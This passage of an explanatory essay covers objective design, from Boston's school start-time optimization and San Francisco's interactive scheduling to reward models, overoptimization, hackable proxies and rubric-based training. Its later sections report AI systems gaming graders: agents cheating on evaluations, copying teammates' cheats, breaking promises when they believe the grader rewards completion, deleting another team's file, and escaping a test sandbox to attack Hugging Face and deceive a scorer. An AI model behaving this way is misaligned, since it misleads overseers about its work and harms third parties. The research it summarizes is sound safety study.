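Nobody could plan bus routes for every possible combination of start times, so the team used a proxy for transport costs. A separate program produced several possible sets of bus trips for each school. The team then scored every pair of trips by how easily one bus could make both. A pair scores -1 if the second trip can begin as soon as the first ends, and the score rises to 0 as the wait approaches a set limit. The team added up these scores for each pair of schools at each pair of start times, with a lower total suggesting lower transport costs.

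This proxy had a flaw. Minimizing it put too few schools in the early and late slots, which increased the number of buses. Bertsimas and colleagues blame the fact that the proxy considers only two schools at a time. An invented example with 60 trips shows the problem. Suppose a bus can make one trip in each of three slots, and a pair counts if its trips are in neighbouring slots:

| Early, middle and late trips | Compatible pairs | Buses needed |
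|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20 | 800 | 20 |
| 15, 30, 15 | 900 | 30 |

A middle trip can pair with an early or a late one, so moving more trips to the middle creates more pairs, but each of the 30 middle trips needs its own bus. The team added a reward for spreading out start times and used data to set its weight. In the example, a reward of 1 for each hour between the trips in every pair restores the even split. A much larger reward would leave no trips in the middle slot.

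The full objective is a weighted sum of the timetable's costs on each of the district's goals:

minimize Σₖ η(k) · C(k)

Here C(k) is the cost on goal k and η(k) is its weight. After a consultation that began in 2016, the district settled on four main goals, which it wanted to achieve equitably: start more high school students after 8:00, dismiss fewer elementary students after 4:00, give priority to schools with many special education students, and save money on buses to spend in classrooms. The district chose the weights, but the paper does not publish them, so readers can't tell how many late dismissals counted as much as one bus.

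The solver picked a few schools at random, found their best start times while holding the other schools' times fixed, and repeated this until the plan stopped improving. This method works well on test problems but cannot prove that a plan is the best possible. The team explored tens of thousands of trade-offs before the district chose the scenario labeled "Optimal."

That scenario would have cut the share of high school students starting before 8:00 from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary students dismissed after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. The team estimated that it would make up to $18 million available for classrooms.

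### Two weeks in December

The Boston School Committee unanimously approved the policy on December 6, 2017. Families then saw the new times for their own schools. The law professor Ellen Goodman reports in *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019) that the plan changed 84% of start times, or about 105 of the 125 schools. District officials said some schools would have to shift by two hours or more.

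Goodman also reports that some elementary schools would have started at 7:15 instead of 9:30. Parents complained about lost sleep, the cost of after-school care, and children in one family starting at very different times. Others said their teenagers would finish too late for jobs and sports. More than 8,000 people signed a petition, and some 80 testified against the plan.

Many of the protesters came from wealthier areas, but civil rights groups also objected. In their *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*, they backed later high school starts but said no research supported starting the youngest children at 7:15. They also argued that the burden would fall disproportionately on families of color, even though the district had spread the changes equally across racial groups.

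On December 22, Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the plan. GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017) quotes him explaining that the changes "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". The district kept the team's new bus routes, which had already taken about 50 buses off the road.

### Did the objective leave out disruption?

The published goals contain no penalty for changing a school's start time. The omission was deliberate. Goodman reports in the first part of her essay for The Regulatory Review that administrators told the School Committee these goals had been chosen over others, including "minimizing overall change in the system". In their technical appendix, Bertsimas and colleagues explain how to add such a penalty. Without one, the solver would change a school's start time by two hours for any gain on the other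 goals, as one would expect from the theorem on omitted attributes.

The effect of a penalty for changing start times would have depended on its formula as well as its weight. If the penalty grew in proportion to the minutes moved, moving one school by two hours would add as much as moving eight schools by 15 minutes each. If it grew with the square of the minutes, the two-hour move would add eight times as much as the eight smaller moves combined. A flat penalty for each school moved would favour a few very large changes over many small ones.

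The goal for young children was also one-sided, because it counted only late dismissals. Boston Public Schools' slides, *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), mention schools that finished at 4:10. A school open from 9:30 to 4:10 could meet the goal by moving to 9:15 to 3:55, or equally well by moving to 7:15 to 1:55. Once the high schools had left the early slots, moving elementary schools into them let buses make more trips. One father told WHDH, in *Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback*, that a 2:00 dismissal would make it very hard for his wife to go back to work.

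The equity measure had a similar gap, because it counted who got the popular start times but not how hard it was for a family to adapt to a new one. Under the plan, about 54% of students in each major racial group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00, whereas under the old timetable only white students had come close, at 39%. But a parent with fixed shifts and no money for a babysitter may lose more from a one-hour change than a parent who can work from home.

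The record is strong evidence that the objective left out something important, but weaker evidence of how much weight disruption should have had, because giving disruption overwhelming weight would have left teenagers starting before 8:00.

### A conflict the old timetable hid

The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) instead calls the dispute a fundamentally human conflict that no amount of computing could settle, and says the algorithm "made the choices stark". Few parents had realized that starting high schools later would mean starting younger children earlier.

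Much of this is true. If a city wants each bus to serve several schools, some schools have to start early, and under the 1990 timetable many of those schools served teenagers. Economically disadvantaged teenagers were especially likely to start before 7:30. Families used to this arrangement could easily overlook its drawbacks, while the new plan's drawbacks were listed school by school.

But the conflict between teenagers and young children doesn't show that 105 schools had to change their start times. Bertsimas and colleagues published a curve showing how many extra buses it would take to satisfy more people in a survey, but not one showing how much the district would lose by changing fewer schools' start times. Goodman writes that more stability would have meant less equity. That is likely, but without such a curve nobody can say whether a much less disruptive plan would have achieved most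 of the gains.

### Asking people before there was a plan

By its own count, the district collected survey answers from 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff and held 17 events. But Citizens for Public Schools' *Statement on Boston Public Schools Start Times to Boston School Committee* (2018) complains that the district asked parents only for general opinions and never showed them the actual changes during 18 months of engagement.

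The survey asked people to rate start times from 7:00 to 9:30 on a scale from 1 to 7. The team rescaled the answers so that each person's favourite time scored 1 and their least favourite scored 0. It then gave parents twice the weight of staff. The district later stopped using the average score as a goal, because every start time had supporters and critics at every school. Raising satisfaction slightly could also require dozens of extra buses.

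Even if the district had kept this score, it would have measured disruption poorly. Someone who rates 7:30 and 8:30 equally may still have arranged a job around one of them. The ratings also don't capture whether a family could manage three different bus schedules, because that depends on the times of several schools at once. People often discover such preferences only when they see a specific plan. Fewer people responded at schools with more disadvantaged students, so the survey collected the least information about families who might find it hardest to adapt.

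Joichi Ito of MIT, quoted in The Regulatory Review, thought people would have judged the new schedule better overall if they had understood what the algorithm was optimizing for. Goodman is less sure, since too many families may have found the change unacceptable however well the district explained it. Her doubt seems justified, because better explanations would not have made a 7:15 start any easier for a parent whose job begins at 9:00. Showing families a draft would have helped mainly if the district had been willing to change the objective in response, but they saw one only after the School Committee had voted.

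### Treating the optimum as a draft

Operations researchers had anticipated much of this. Brill (1979), in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*, warned that models of public problems leave out important elements, so the best plan may not lie on the Pareto front. A plan that looks worse than another on every modelled goal can still be better once people consider the omitted elements. He proposed using models to generate alternatives and prompt human creativity rather than to find "the answer".

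The approach became known as *modelling to generate alternatives*. In a common version, the solver first finds the best plan, with a cost of f*. The analyst then allows a small loss, ε, and solves a second problem:

maximize the number of schools whose time differs from the first plan

subject to f(x) ≤ (1 + ε) · f*

and all the original constraints

The solver can repeat this, each time looking for a plan that differs as much as possible from all the earlier ones.

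In an invented district, one bus serves schools A, B and C, so the three schools must start at three different times. They now start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30 respectively. The possible timetables are:

| 7:30 | 8:30 | 9:30 | Cost | Schools that move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | B | 100 | 3 |
| B | C | A | 101 | 3 |
| B | A | C | 103 | 2 |
| A | B | C | 104 | 0 |
| A | C | B | 107 | 2 |
| C | B | A | 110 | 2 |

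The cheapest plan moves every school. With an allowed loss of 5%, the next two rounds return the plans that cost 101 and 104, because both give every school a different time from the cheapest plan and from each other. The plan that costs 104 is the current timetable. Three other plans cost less, but many families would happily accept a 4% higher cost to keep it. If the analyst had allowed a loss of only 3%, they would never have seen it.

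When people already know what the objective leaves out, they can have the solver optimize for it within the same 5% tolerance. Here, the solver can move as few schools as possible while keeping the cost within 5% of the minimum, which returns the current timetable in one step. Boston's officials could have done this, since they had considered minimizing change. Generating alternatives is more useful for values that nobody has named yet, but it isn't guaranteed to work. With 125 schools, there may be a huge number of plans within 5% of the best, and the few that a solver picks for being different may all be just as disruptive.

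### San Francisco

Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, two members of the Boston team, worked with Zhen Lian on a more interactive approach in San Francisco. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue teaches, the city's school district asked for help in December 2020. A new state law required high schools to start no earlier than 8:30 and middle schools no earlier than 8:00, and the district's schools had as many as 18 different start times.

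The researchers aimed for plans that were good enough instead of the best possible. A simpler estimate of bus costs let them produce a schedule in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston, so officials can test many more ideas in a day. The team narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand good options and built a spreadsheet in which policymakers could tick boxes to add constraints and see the best remaining plans.

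By April 2021, the San Francisco Unified School District (SFUSD) had assigned its schools new start times of 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. The plan saved nearly $5.5 million a year on buses. It also aligned end times at many nearby elementary schools so that teachers could train together, a benefit that a model of bus costs alone would not have included. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, the team's paper on the project, calls these the first school start time changes in the United States to come from optimization. The three times still appear in SFUSD's *School Start and End Times for 2025-26*.

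The paper also reports a survey of about 27,000 parents and staff in 2022. *Surprise?* (2023), a Georgia Tech research summary, puts average satisfaction at 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral. This is a much better response than a petition with 8,000 signatures, but only slightly above neutral.

San Francisco's success is also weak evidence for the interactive tool itself, because the district had two advantages that Boston lacked. The law forced it to act, and students were learning online in 2020-21, so the new times replaced routines that the pandemic had already disrupted. It is also unclear how much ordinary families took part. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) includes parents among the users of the San Francisco tools, but UVA Darden mentions only policymakers.

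Drossman and colleagues tested the value of going back and forth in a more controlled way. They had language models play principals, parents and officials, each with a hidden formula for scoring timetables, and talk to another language model that could run a solver. Together they had to schedule ten schools with three possible start times, which allows 59,049 timetables. In nearly 3,500 conversations, the model with the solver found the timetable with the highest hidden score 65% of the time. With a single exchange, it found it only 17% of the time, even when the simulated person tried to share everything relevant at the start.

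That is a large gain, but the hidden formula was fixed before each conversation began. The experiment therefore shows that conversation helps bring out preferences that already exist. It is weaker evidence about parents who work out what they want while looking at a draft, or about groups who want different things and have to share one timetable.

### Faults a reviewer cannot see

Drafts and alternatives help when people can recognize a bad plan by looking at it. Parents could easily see how a 7:15 start would affect their mornings. But they could not have seen the flaw in Boston's first bus proxy, because a timetable with a crowded middle slot looks normal. The team had to calculate the number of buses separately to find it.

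Asking for more plans from the same model doesn't help with this kind of error, since each plan relies on the same estimates. A large error can also make every good plan score too far below the highest-scoring plan to be included. In Dantzig's first computer diet, almost all of the score came from 500 gallons of vinegar. Any plan within 5% of that score would have needed about 475 gallons, so asking for more alternatives within that range would never have produced a sensible meal.

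Some effects take years to appear, such as any harm very early starts do to young children's learning. Others depend on people who never see the draft, or who see it but have no influence over the choice. The San Francisco summary reports an average satisfaction of 2.98 among African American respondents and 3.41 among Asian respondents. Officials comparing bus costs and start times could not have seen that difference in the plan. They learned of it only by asking families after a year of the new times.

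## Reward models and weighted rubrics: how learned rewards are exploited

Families in San Francisco judged a timetable that was already in use, whereas developers of AI models turn people's judgements into the objective itself. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and training then favours answers that the reward model scores highly. Nobody has to list the values involved or give them weights. But the reward model's predictions contain errors, and training a model to earn high scores also trains it to exploit those errors.

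### From comparisons to a score

A *reward model* is a model trained on human judgements to score an AI system's outputs. It is usually a language model altered to return a single number instead of text. Its training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one a person preferred. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. Training adjusts the reward model until this formula fits the labels as well as possible:

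probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) - r(A)))

Equal scores mean a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 3 means 95%. Only differences between scores matter, so the scale has no meaningful zero. In the Albanian example, the arbitrary choice of zero determined the law on divorce, but here it does no harm because training only compares answers with one another.

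Developers then maximize the score in one of two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the model writes n answers and a program returns the one with the highest score. In *reinforcement learning*, the model answers many prompts, and the training program repeatedly adjusts it to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. Papers call the model in training the *policy*.

Both methods move the answers away from those the model would originally have given. The *KL divergence* measures how far they have moved. It is 0 when nothing has changed, and it grows as formerly rare answers become common. For best-of-n sampling, it equals ln n - (n - 1)/n, which is 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

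### Better scores, worse answers

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), from OpenAI, is the classic measurement of how far this can go. Human labels in the quantity needed would have cost too much, so the team replaced the human judges with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The large model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then maximized a small model's score and tracked the large model's score, which they called the gold score.

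The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the team fitted these curves to the change in the gold score:

- best-of-n sampling: d · (α - β · d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (α - β · ln d)

The number α sets how fast the answers improve at first, and β sets how fast further optimization makes them worse. The team chose the first formula from data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000.

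To see what the first curve implies, take an invented reward model with an α of 1 and a β of 0.4:

| Answers to choose from | d | Change in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| 12 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.46 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 0 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | -0.84 |

Choosing the highest-scoring of 12 answers helps most. Choosing from 1,400 is no better than taking the first answer, and choosing from 60,000 is much worse.

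Larger reward models had a lower β, so their scores remained useful for longer. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. The team compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and both overoptimized by almost the same amount.

Random errors, which cause the optimizer's curse, cannot explain the fall, because if the errors were independent and normally distributed, the gold score would still rise, though more slowly than the small model's score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike any in the training comparisons. If longer answers were always better in those comparisons, the reward model may learn to reward extra length without limit. In other experiments, the team had seen trained models produce very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Dantzig's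 dry weight measure failed in a similar way, since it works tolerably for ordinary meals but very badly for 200 bouillon cubes.

A common safeguard subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward. In this experiment, the penalty only had the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, although the team warns that this may depend on the training settings.

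Collecting new comparisons along the way should help more. With the invented α and β in the second formula, one long run to a d of 10 gains 0.8, while four runs of 2.5 each, with a new reward model before each run, gain 6.3 in total. This assumes that distances add up across runs and that each new reward model scores the new answers as accurately as the first one scored the original answers.

The experiment leaves out labeling errors, because the large model's labels were correct by definition. Human labelers sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right. In an earlier project, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it.

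Some later methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve fits these methods too, when judgements by the language model GPT-4 replace the gold score. Removing the separate reward model therefore doesn't remove the problem. Correcting for length didn't remove it either, and may have made it worse. How the curve depends on the amount of data is less clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 experiment varied the number of comparisons without finding an explicit law for its effect, which would be useful to developers with a budget for labels.

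### When a proxy is safe to maximize

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy as *hackable* if one possible behaviour can score higher on it than another that is truly better. If no such pair of behaviours exists, the proxy is *unhackable*. An unhackable proxy may be incomplete, but raising its score can never make things worse.

Their main example has the same form as choosing norms. A robot decides which rooms to clean out of three, and the value of its choice is the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans.

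| True value (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic outscores the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the attic and bedroom outscore the kitchen |

The last row is the airport problem again, with two minor rooms outscoring an important one.

The first proxy ignores the kitchen but is still safe as long as the robot makes definite choices. It is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and is truly worth 1. Cleaning only the attic with probability one half, and otherwise cleaning nothing, scores 0.5 and is truly worth 0.5, so the proxy ranks the worse behaviour higher.

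The first theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalizes this. Suppose the set of possible policies contains an open set, which roughly means that the system can vary its action probabilities slightly in every direction. Then a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards rates every policy the same. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two such sums rank policies differently and neither is constant, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other, and an open set always has room for that change.

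Considering only policies that score close to the maximum does not avoid the theorem's negative result, because the set of these policies also contains an open set. The result is relevant to language models because they choose each word by probability and training adjusts those probabilities.

The second theorem is more encouraging. If the set of policies is finite and at least two of them behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. The proof gradually changes the true reward into one that reverses the order of two policies. Before any pair is reversed, two policies that the true reward ranked differently become tied. The reward at that point never ranks a worse policy above a better one. In a finite set, there need not be other policies close enough to the tied pair for this reward to rank them in the wrong order.

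The first theorem doesn't apply to a short list of candidate norms, because the list allows only finitely many selections. The second theorem shows that a safe set of scores exists, but not that the scores a town has written down are safe. Two of the four proxies in the table fail with just eight possible selections. Confirming that a proxy is safe requires the true values, which the town is trying to approximate. With a short list, a program can partly check the scores by computing every selection's total and comparing the order with any judgements that residents are sure about.

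The definition is very strict, as Skalse's team admits. One pair of behaviours can make a proxy hackable, however unlikely training is to reach either, so a hackable proxy may never cause trouble. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to practice. According to the summary in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), the proxy must correlate with the true reward for some reference policy, and it is hackable if maximizing it gives a lower true reward than that policy. The 2025 paper proves that its repaired rewards are not hackable in this weaker sense. This guarantee is useful, but a proxy could meet it while achieving almost none of the possible improvement.

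### Rubrics: written criteria and a model as judge

For many tasks, such as giving medical advice, no simple test can tell whether an answer is good. Developers increasingly train models on *rubrics* for such tasks. People or models write a list of criteria for each prompt and give each one a weight. Another model, the judge, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the usual formula:

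reward = Σₖ wₖ · sₖ / Σₖ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion satisfied and 0 otherwise. This objective is a hybrid of the two kinds, because its weighted sum is as easy to read as the one for norms, but the judge that supplies its inputs is a neural network.

Both the criteria in a rubric and the judge that applies them can be wrong. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). During training, a panel of three much more capable models graded the same answers with the same rubrics. Whenever the training judge gave the model credit for a criterion it had not met 25 steps earlier,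 the researchers checked whether all three panel models rejected the credit.

| Training judge | Wrong share of new credits, medical | Wrong share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the weak judge wrongly gave credit in only 10% of its medical verdicts and 20% of its science verdicts, as measured against the panel's majority, a looser standard than unanimous rejection. A developer who tested the judge at that stage would have greatly underestimated the problem, because training favours answers that the judge wrongly credits.

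Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits by cause:

- In 36%, the answer met only part of a criterion. If a criterion asks for a dose and a warning about alcohol, for instance, the judge might accept the dose alone.
- In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or did not contain.
- In 29%, the answer was about the right topic but did not make the required point.

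The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, in nearly the same proportions.

Even with the strong judge, the rubrics were flawed. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges rating overall quality without a rubric preferred the original model's. The trained model had improved mostly on completeness and on criteria that require something to be present, while its answers had become less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

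The border example helps to explain this. Every weight in these rubrics was positive, so an extra paragraph could lose points only if a criterion rewarded brevity or omission. Otherwise, adding material carried no penalty and might satisfy one more criterion, much as adding a norm always raised the total under the 2017 formula. The study's reward formula allows negative weights, which give credit for avoiding a fault, but the data contained none.

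The judges without a rubric are also models and may have biases, such as a bias toward short answers, though that would not obviously explain why the answers became less accurate. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the strong judge kept improving until the end of training. But HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so it might reward the same excess.

### Which rubric repairs help

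The clearest evidence is for using a better judge, though it costs more. With the weak judge, the policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the score did not fall back with the strong judge. But a better judge also applies a bad rubric more faithfully, so it can't help with anything the rubric leaves out.

Stopping early also works if the developer knows when to stop, but the training score doesn't help with this because it keeps rising. Mahmoud's team found a signal that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how probable the policy found those answers with and without the rubric. As the policy learns the rubric's criteria, the two probabilities get closer. Within each run, this measure correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of that score's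 peak.

*Rubric Dropout* proposes randomly removing some criteria at each training step, so that the policy never trains on the same rubric twice. If all criteria have equal weight and are equally likely to be removed, an answer's average score doesn't change. Any benefit must then come from the variation between steps, which may make narrow tricks harder to learn. The method cannot add criteria missing from the original rubric. To check for exploitation, the paper uses both the training judge and a stronger judge to grade answers to unfamiliar prompts every 20 steps. It treats a widening gap between their scores as a warning.

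*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs the rubric before training starts. This addresses the cause of the reversal in Mahmoud's study more directly than changing the judge or the training schedule does, but a person or model must still detect the defect from the rubric and sample answers.

Repairs are hard to compare because a real judge has many biases at once. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore plant known biases in a judge. They can then see when the policy starts to exploit a bias and test whether an AI agent that reads the training logs detects it.

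### Cheating on written tests

The reward models and rubrics above are objectives used during training, but much of the recent evidence on reward hacking comes from finished models given written tests or instructions. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports cheating in all of its evaluations of advanced models' capabilities.

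The rates differ enormously between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat while doing ordinary tasks. The figure is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Some of the figures here come from Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
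|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In one run, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. The margins of error are wide (Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%), so small differences in the table mean little. The large differences show that frequent cheating is not inevitable, even among models from one company.

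How often a model hacks its reward also depends on what it sees. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade agents from writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

Among agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record. Vaid also found that adding a single sentence to the instructions could produce much of the effect. When told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who had only an empty record.

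Even though an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. The rejected code still showed them a method that passed the test. In networks of 256 agents, where no code was labelled, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Every agent was a released model with fixed parameters, so none of this involved training. The agents were responding to what they saw during the task. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time.

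### Models that aim at the grader

A model that has learned to exploit one flaw in a grader may have learned only that, or it may have learned to work out what the grader rewards and do it, which would be useful for almost any task. These possibilities are hard to tell apart while the grader rewards what the developers intended.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate them by changing what a model believes. The team, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other claimed the reverse. The team then gave both copies a task they could finish only by breaking a promise.

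They tested saved versions from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version is more honest than the early one when it believes that the grader rewards honesty. A developer whose honesty test is easy for the model to recognize could therefore conclude that training made the model more honest, even though its honesty now depends much more on what it believes the grader rewards.

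Højmark and colleagues also compared the ordinary version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, with versions that others had trained to cheat on tests. Changing the model's beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 33 percentage points on average in the ordinary version and by 86 points in the versions trained to cheat.

These results concern graders in general, which for the team include reward models, written tests and monitoring programs. The documents in the promise experiment described an automatic grader for tasks with checkable results, but a model that has learned to seek high scores from such a grader could presumably seek them from a reward model too.

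The essay *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to explore the hypothesis that training on more kinds of task makes a model more likely to seek reward deliberately, instead of relying on behaviours that merely happen to earn it. Suppose a training run has 1,000 rounds spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can be reinforced in only 10 rounds, whereas guessing what the grader checks can be reinforced in all 1,000.

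In the toy model, a reward-seeking strategy dominates by the end of training if the training is varied enough, however low the strategy's starting probability. This is so far a hypothesis from a model. If it holds, it would be awkward for developers, because varying the training is also a standard way to stop a policy from relying on a narrow trick.

### Comparing the solver and the trained model

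| | Solver with written scores | Model trained on a learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Can people read the objective? | Yes, including every number | No, it is spread across a neural network |
| How exact is the maximization? | Often provably exact | Partial, depending on the method and when it stops |
| What can it choose? | Only options on the list | Any text or action it can produce |
| Where do errors come from? | Scores, lists and constraints that people wrote | Mistaken labels, too few comparisons and unfamiliar outputs |
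| Does exploitation carry over to new tasks? | Only if someone reuses the faulty numbers | It can |
| How do people repair a fault? | They correct the formulation and solve again | They collect new judgements and train again |

Exact maximization makes some faults easier to find. Dantzig's program prescribed 500 gallons of vinegar on its first run, an obvious mistake. A trained policy usually improves before it gets worse, so a flawed reward can look good in early tests. Partial maximization also has a benefit, because the answers are best if training stops near the point where their quality peaks. But a developer who relies on this has to recheck when to stop whenever the training method or the amount of computing changes.

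However bad its scores are, a norm-selection program can only choose some combination of the listed norms for the park, and officials can read all of those norms in advance. An agent's options are much harder to list. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of the closed system they were supposed to stay in and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

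A solver also starts afresh each time, so exploiting a missing constraint at one airport doesn't make it more likely to do so at another. But reward hacking that a model learns in training can spread to unrelated tasks, as it did in several studies that Vaid cites. Vaid's own agents were not being trained, and their cheating carried over only partly. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents without that experience. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with the first agent's notes.

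Fixing a solver's scores takes much less work than fixing a reward model. An official who corrects a weight can see the new answer within minutes and confirm that nothing else in the problem has changed. With a reward model, new comparisons meant to fix one fault may also change scores elsewhere, and finding out takes another round of testing. Rubrics are in between, since people can rewrite a criterion directly but still have to retrain the policy and check the judge.

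One reason to prefer explicit scores where people can write them is that others can inspect and challenge the weights. Anyone could look up the weight of 0.012 that Barcelona's budget gave to healthcare and explain why it was too low. Federal officials could object to Oregon's weight of 0.373 for using a wheelchair because the state had published it. A reward model trained on the same respondents' comparisons might well have reproduced their attitude toward wheelchair use without a separate weight that officials could object to.

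But a reader can audit only the terms that a written objective includes. Boston's objective was short and clear, and it had no term for disruption. If the district had instead trained a reward model on parents' choices between pairs of specific timetables for their own children, the model could have learned to penalize a two-hour shift even if nobody had named disruption as a value. This would have worked only if the pairs included such shifts and the families who would suffer most answered. People can use a learned reward to look for values missing from a written list, then decide openly whether to add them.

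### Treating a written objective as evidence

Another way to allow for missing values is to take the written objective less literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats it as evidence of what its author wanted. The program receives the written objective, a description of the setting it was meant for and a set of possible true objectives, and infers how likely each of these is. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the main assumption clearly: people tend to choose an objective that gives truly good results in the setting they have in mind. By Bayes' rule:

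P(true objective | written objective) ∝ P(true objective) · P(written objective | true objective)

The last factor is large if following the written objective in the original setting would have served the true objective well.

As an invented example, suppose Dantzig wanted his diet to have either as much dry weight as possible, or a lot of dry weight but only a little salt, and that the two aims are equally likely at first. He wrote his objective with ordinary menus in mind, and on those menus both aims lead to much the same meals. His choice of dry weight therefore doesn't favor either aim, and the probabilities stay at one half.

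The program then evaluates a menu with 200 bouillon cubes. Suppose this menu is worth 10 if Dantzig wanted only dry weight and -50 if he also wanted little salt, while an ordinary menu is worth 2 either way. The bouillon menu averages -20, so the program picks the ordinary one. If Dantzig had tested his objective on menus full of bouillon cubes and kept it, it would have been far more likely that he wanted only dry weight, and the program could reasonably have prescribed the bouillon menu.

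*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that inverse reward design reduced reward hacking in the original experiments. The method makes a system cautious in situations its designer had not considered, and the system can ask about them instead of guessing. *Active Inverse Reward Design* adds a program that chooses the questions whose answers would provide the most information about the true objective.

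*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) uses the same idea to make the designer's job easier. The designer writes a separate objective for each setting instead of looking for one that works everywhere, and the program treats them all as independent evidence about a single true objective. A legislature could similarly set value weights separately for the park, the border and the litter rules. Disagreements between the weights would show where a single set would have misled the solver.

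The inference can also be hard to compute, because to judge how much someone's choice of objective reveals, the program has to consider all the others they could have written. The 2018 paper notes that this is intractable unless there are few alternatives, so in practice programs approximate it.

A harder limit is that the program can only consider the possible true objectives somebody has given it. If both objectives for Dantzig's diet had concerned only weight and calories, both would have scored the bouillon cubes highly, and the program would have prescribed all 200 without asking.
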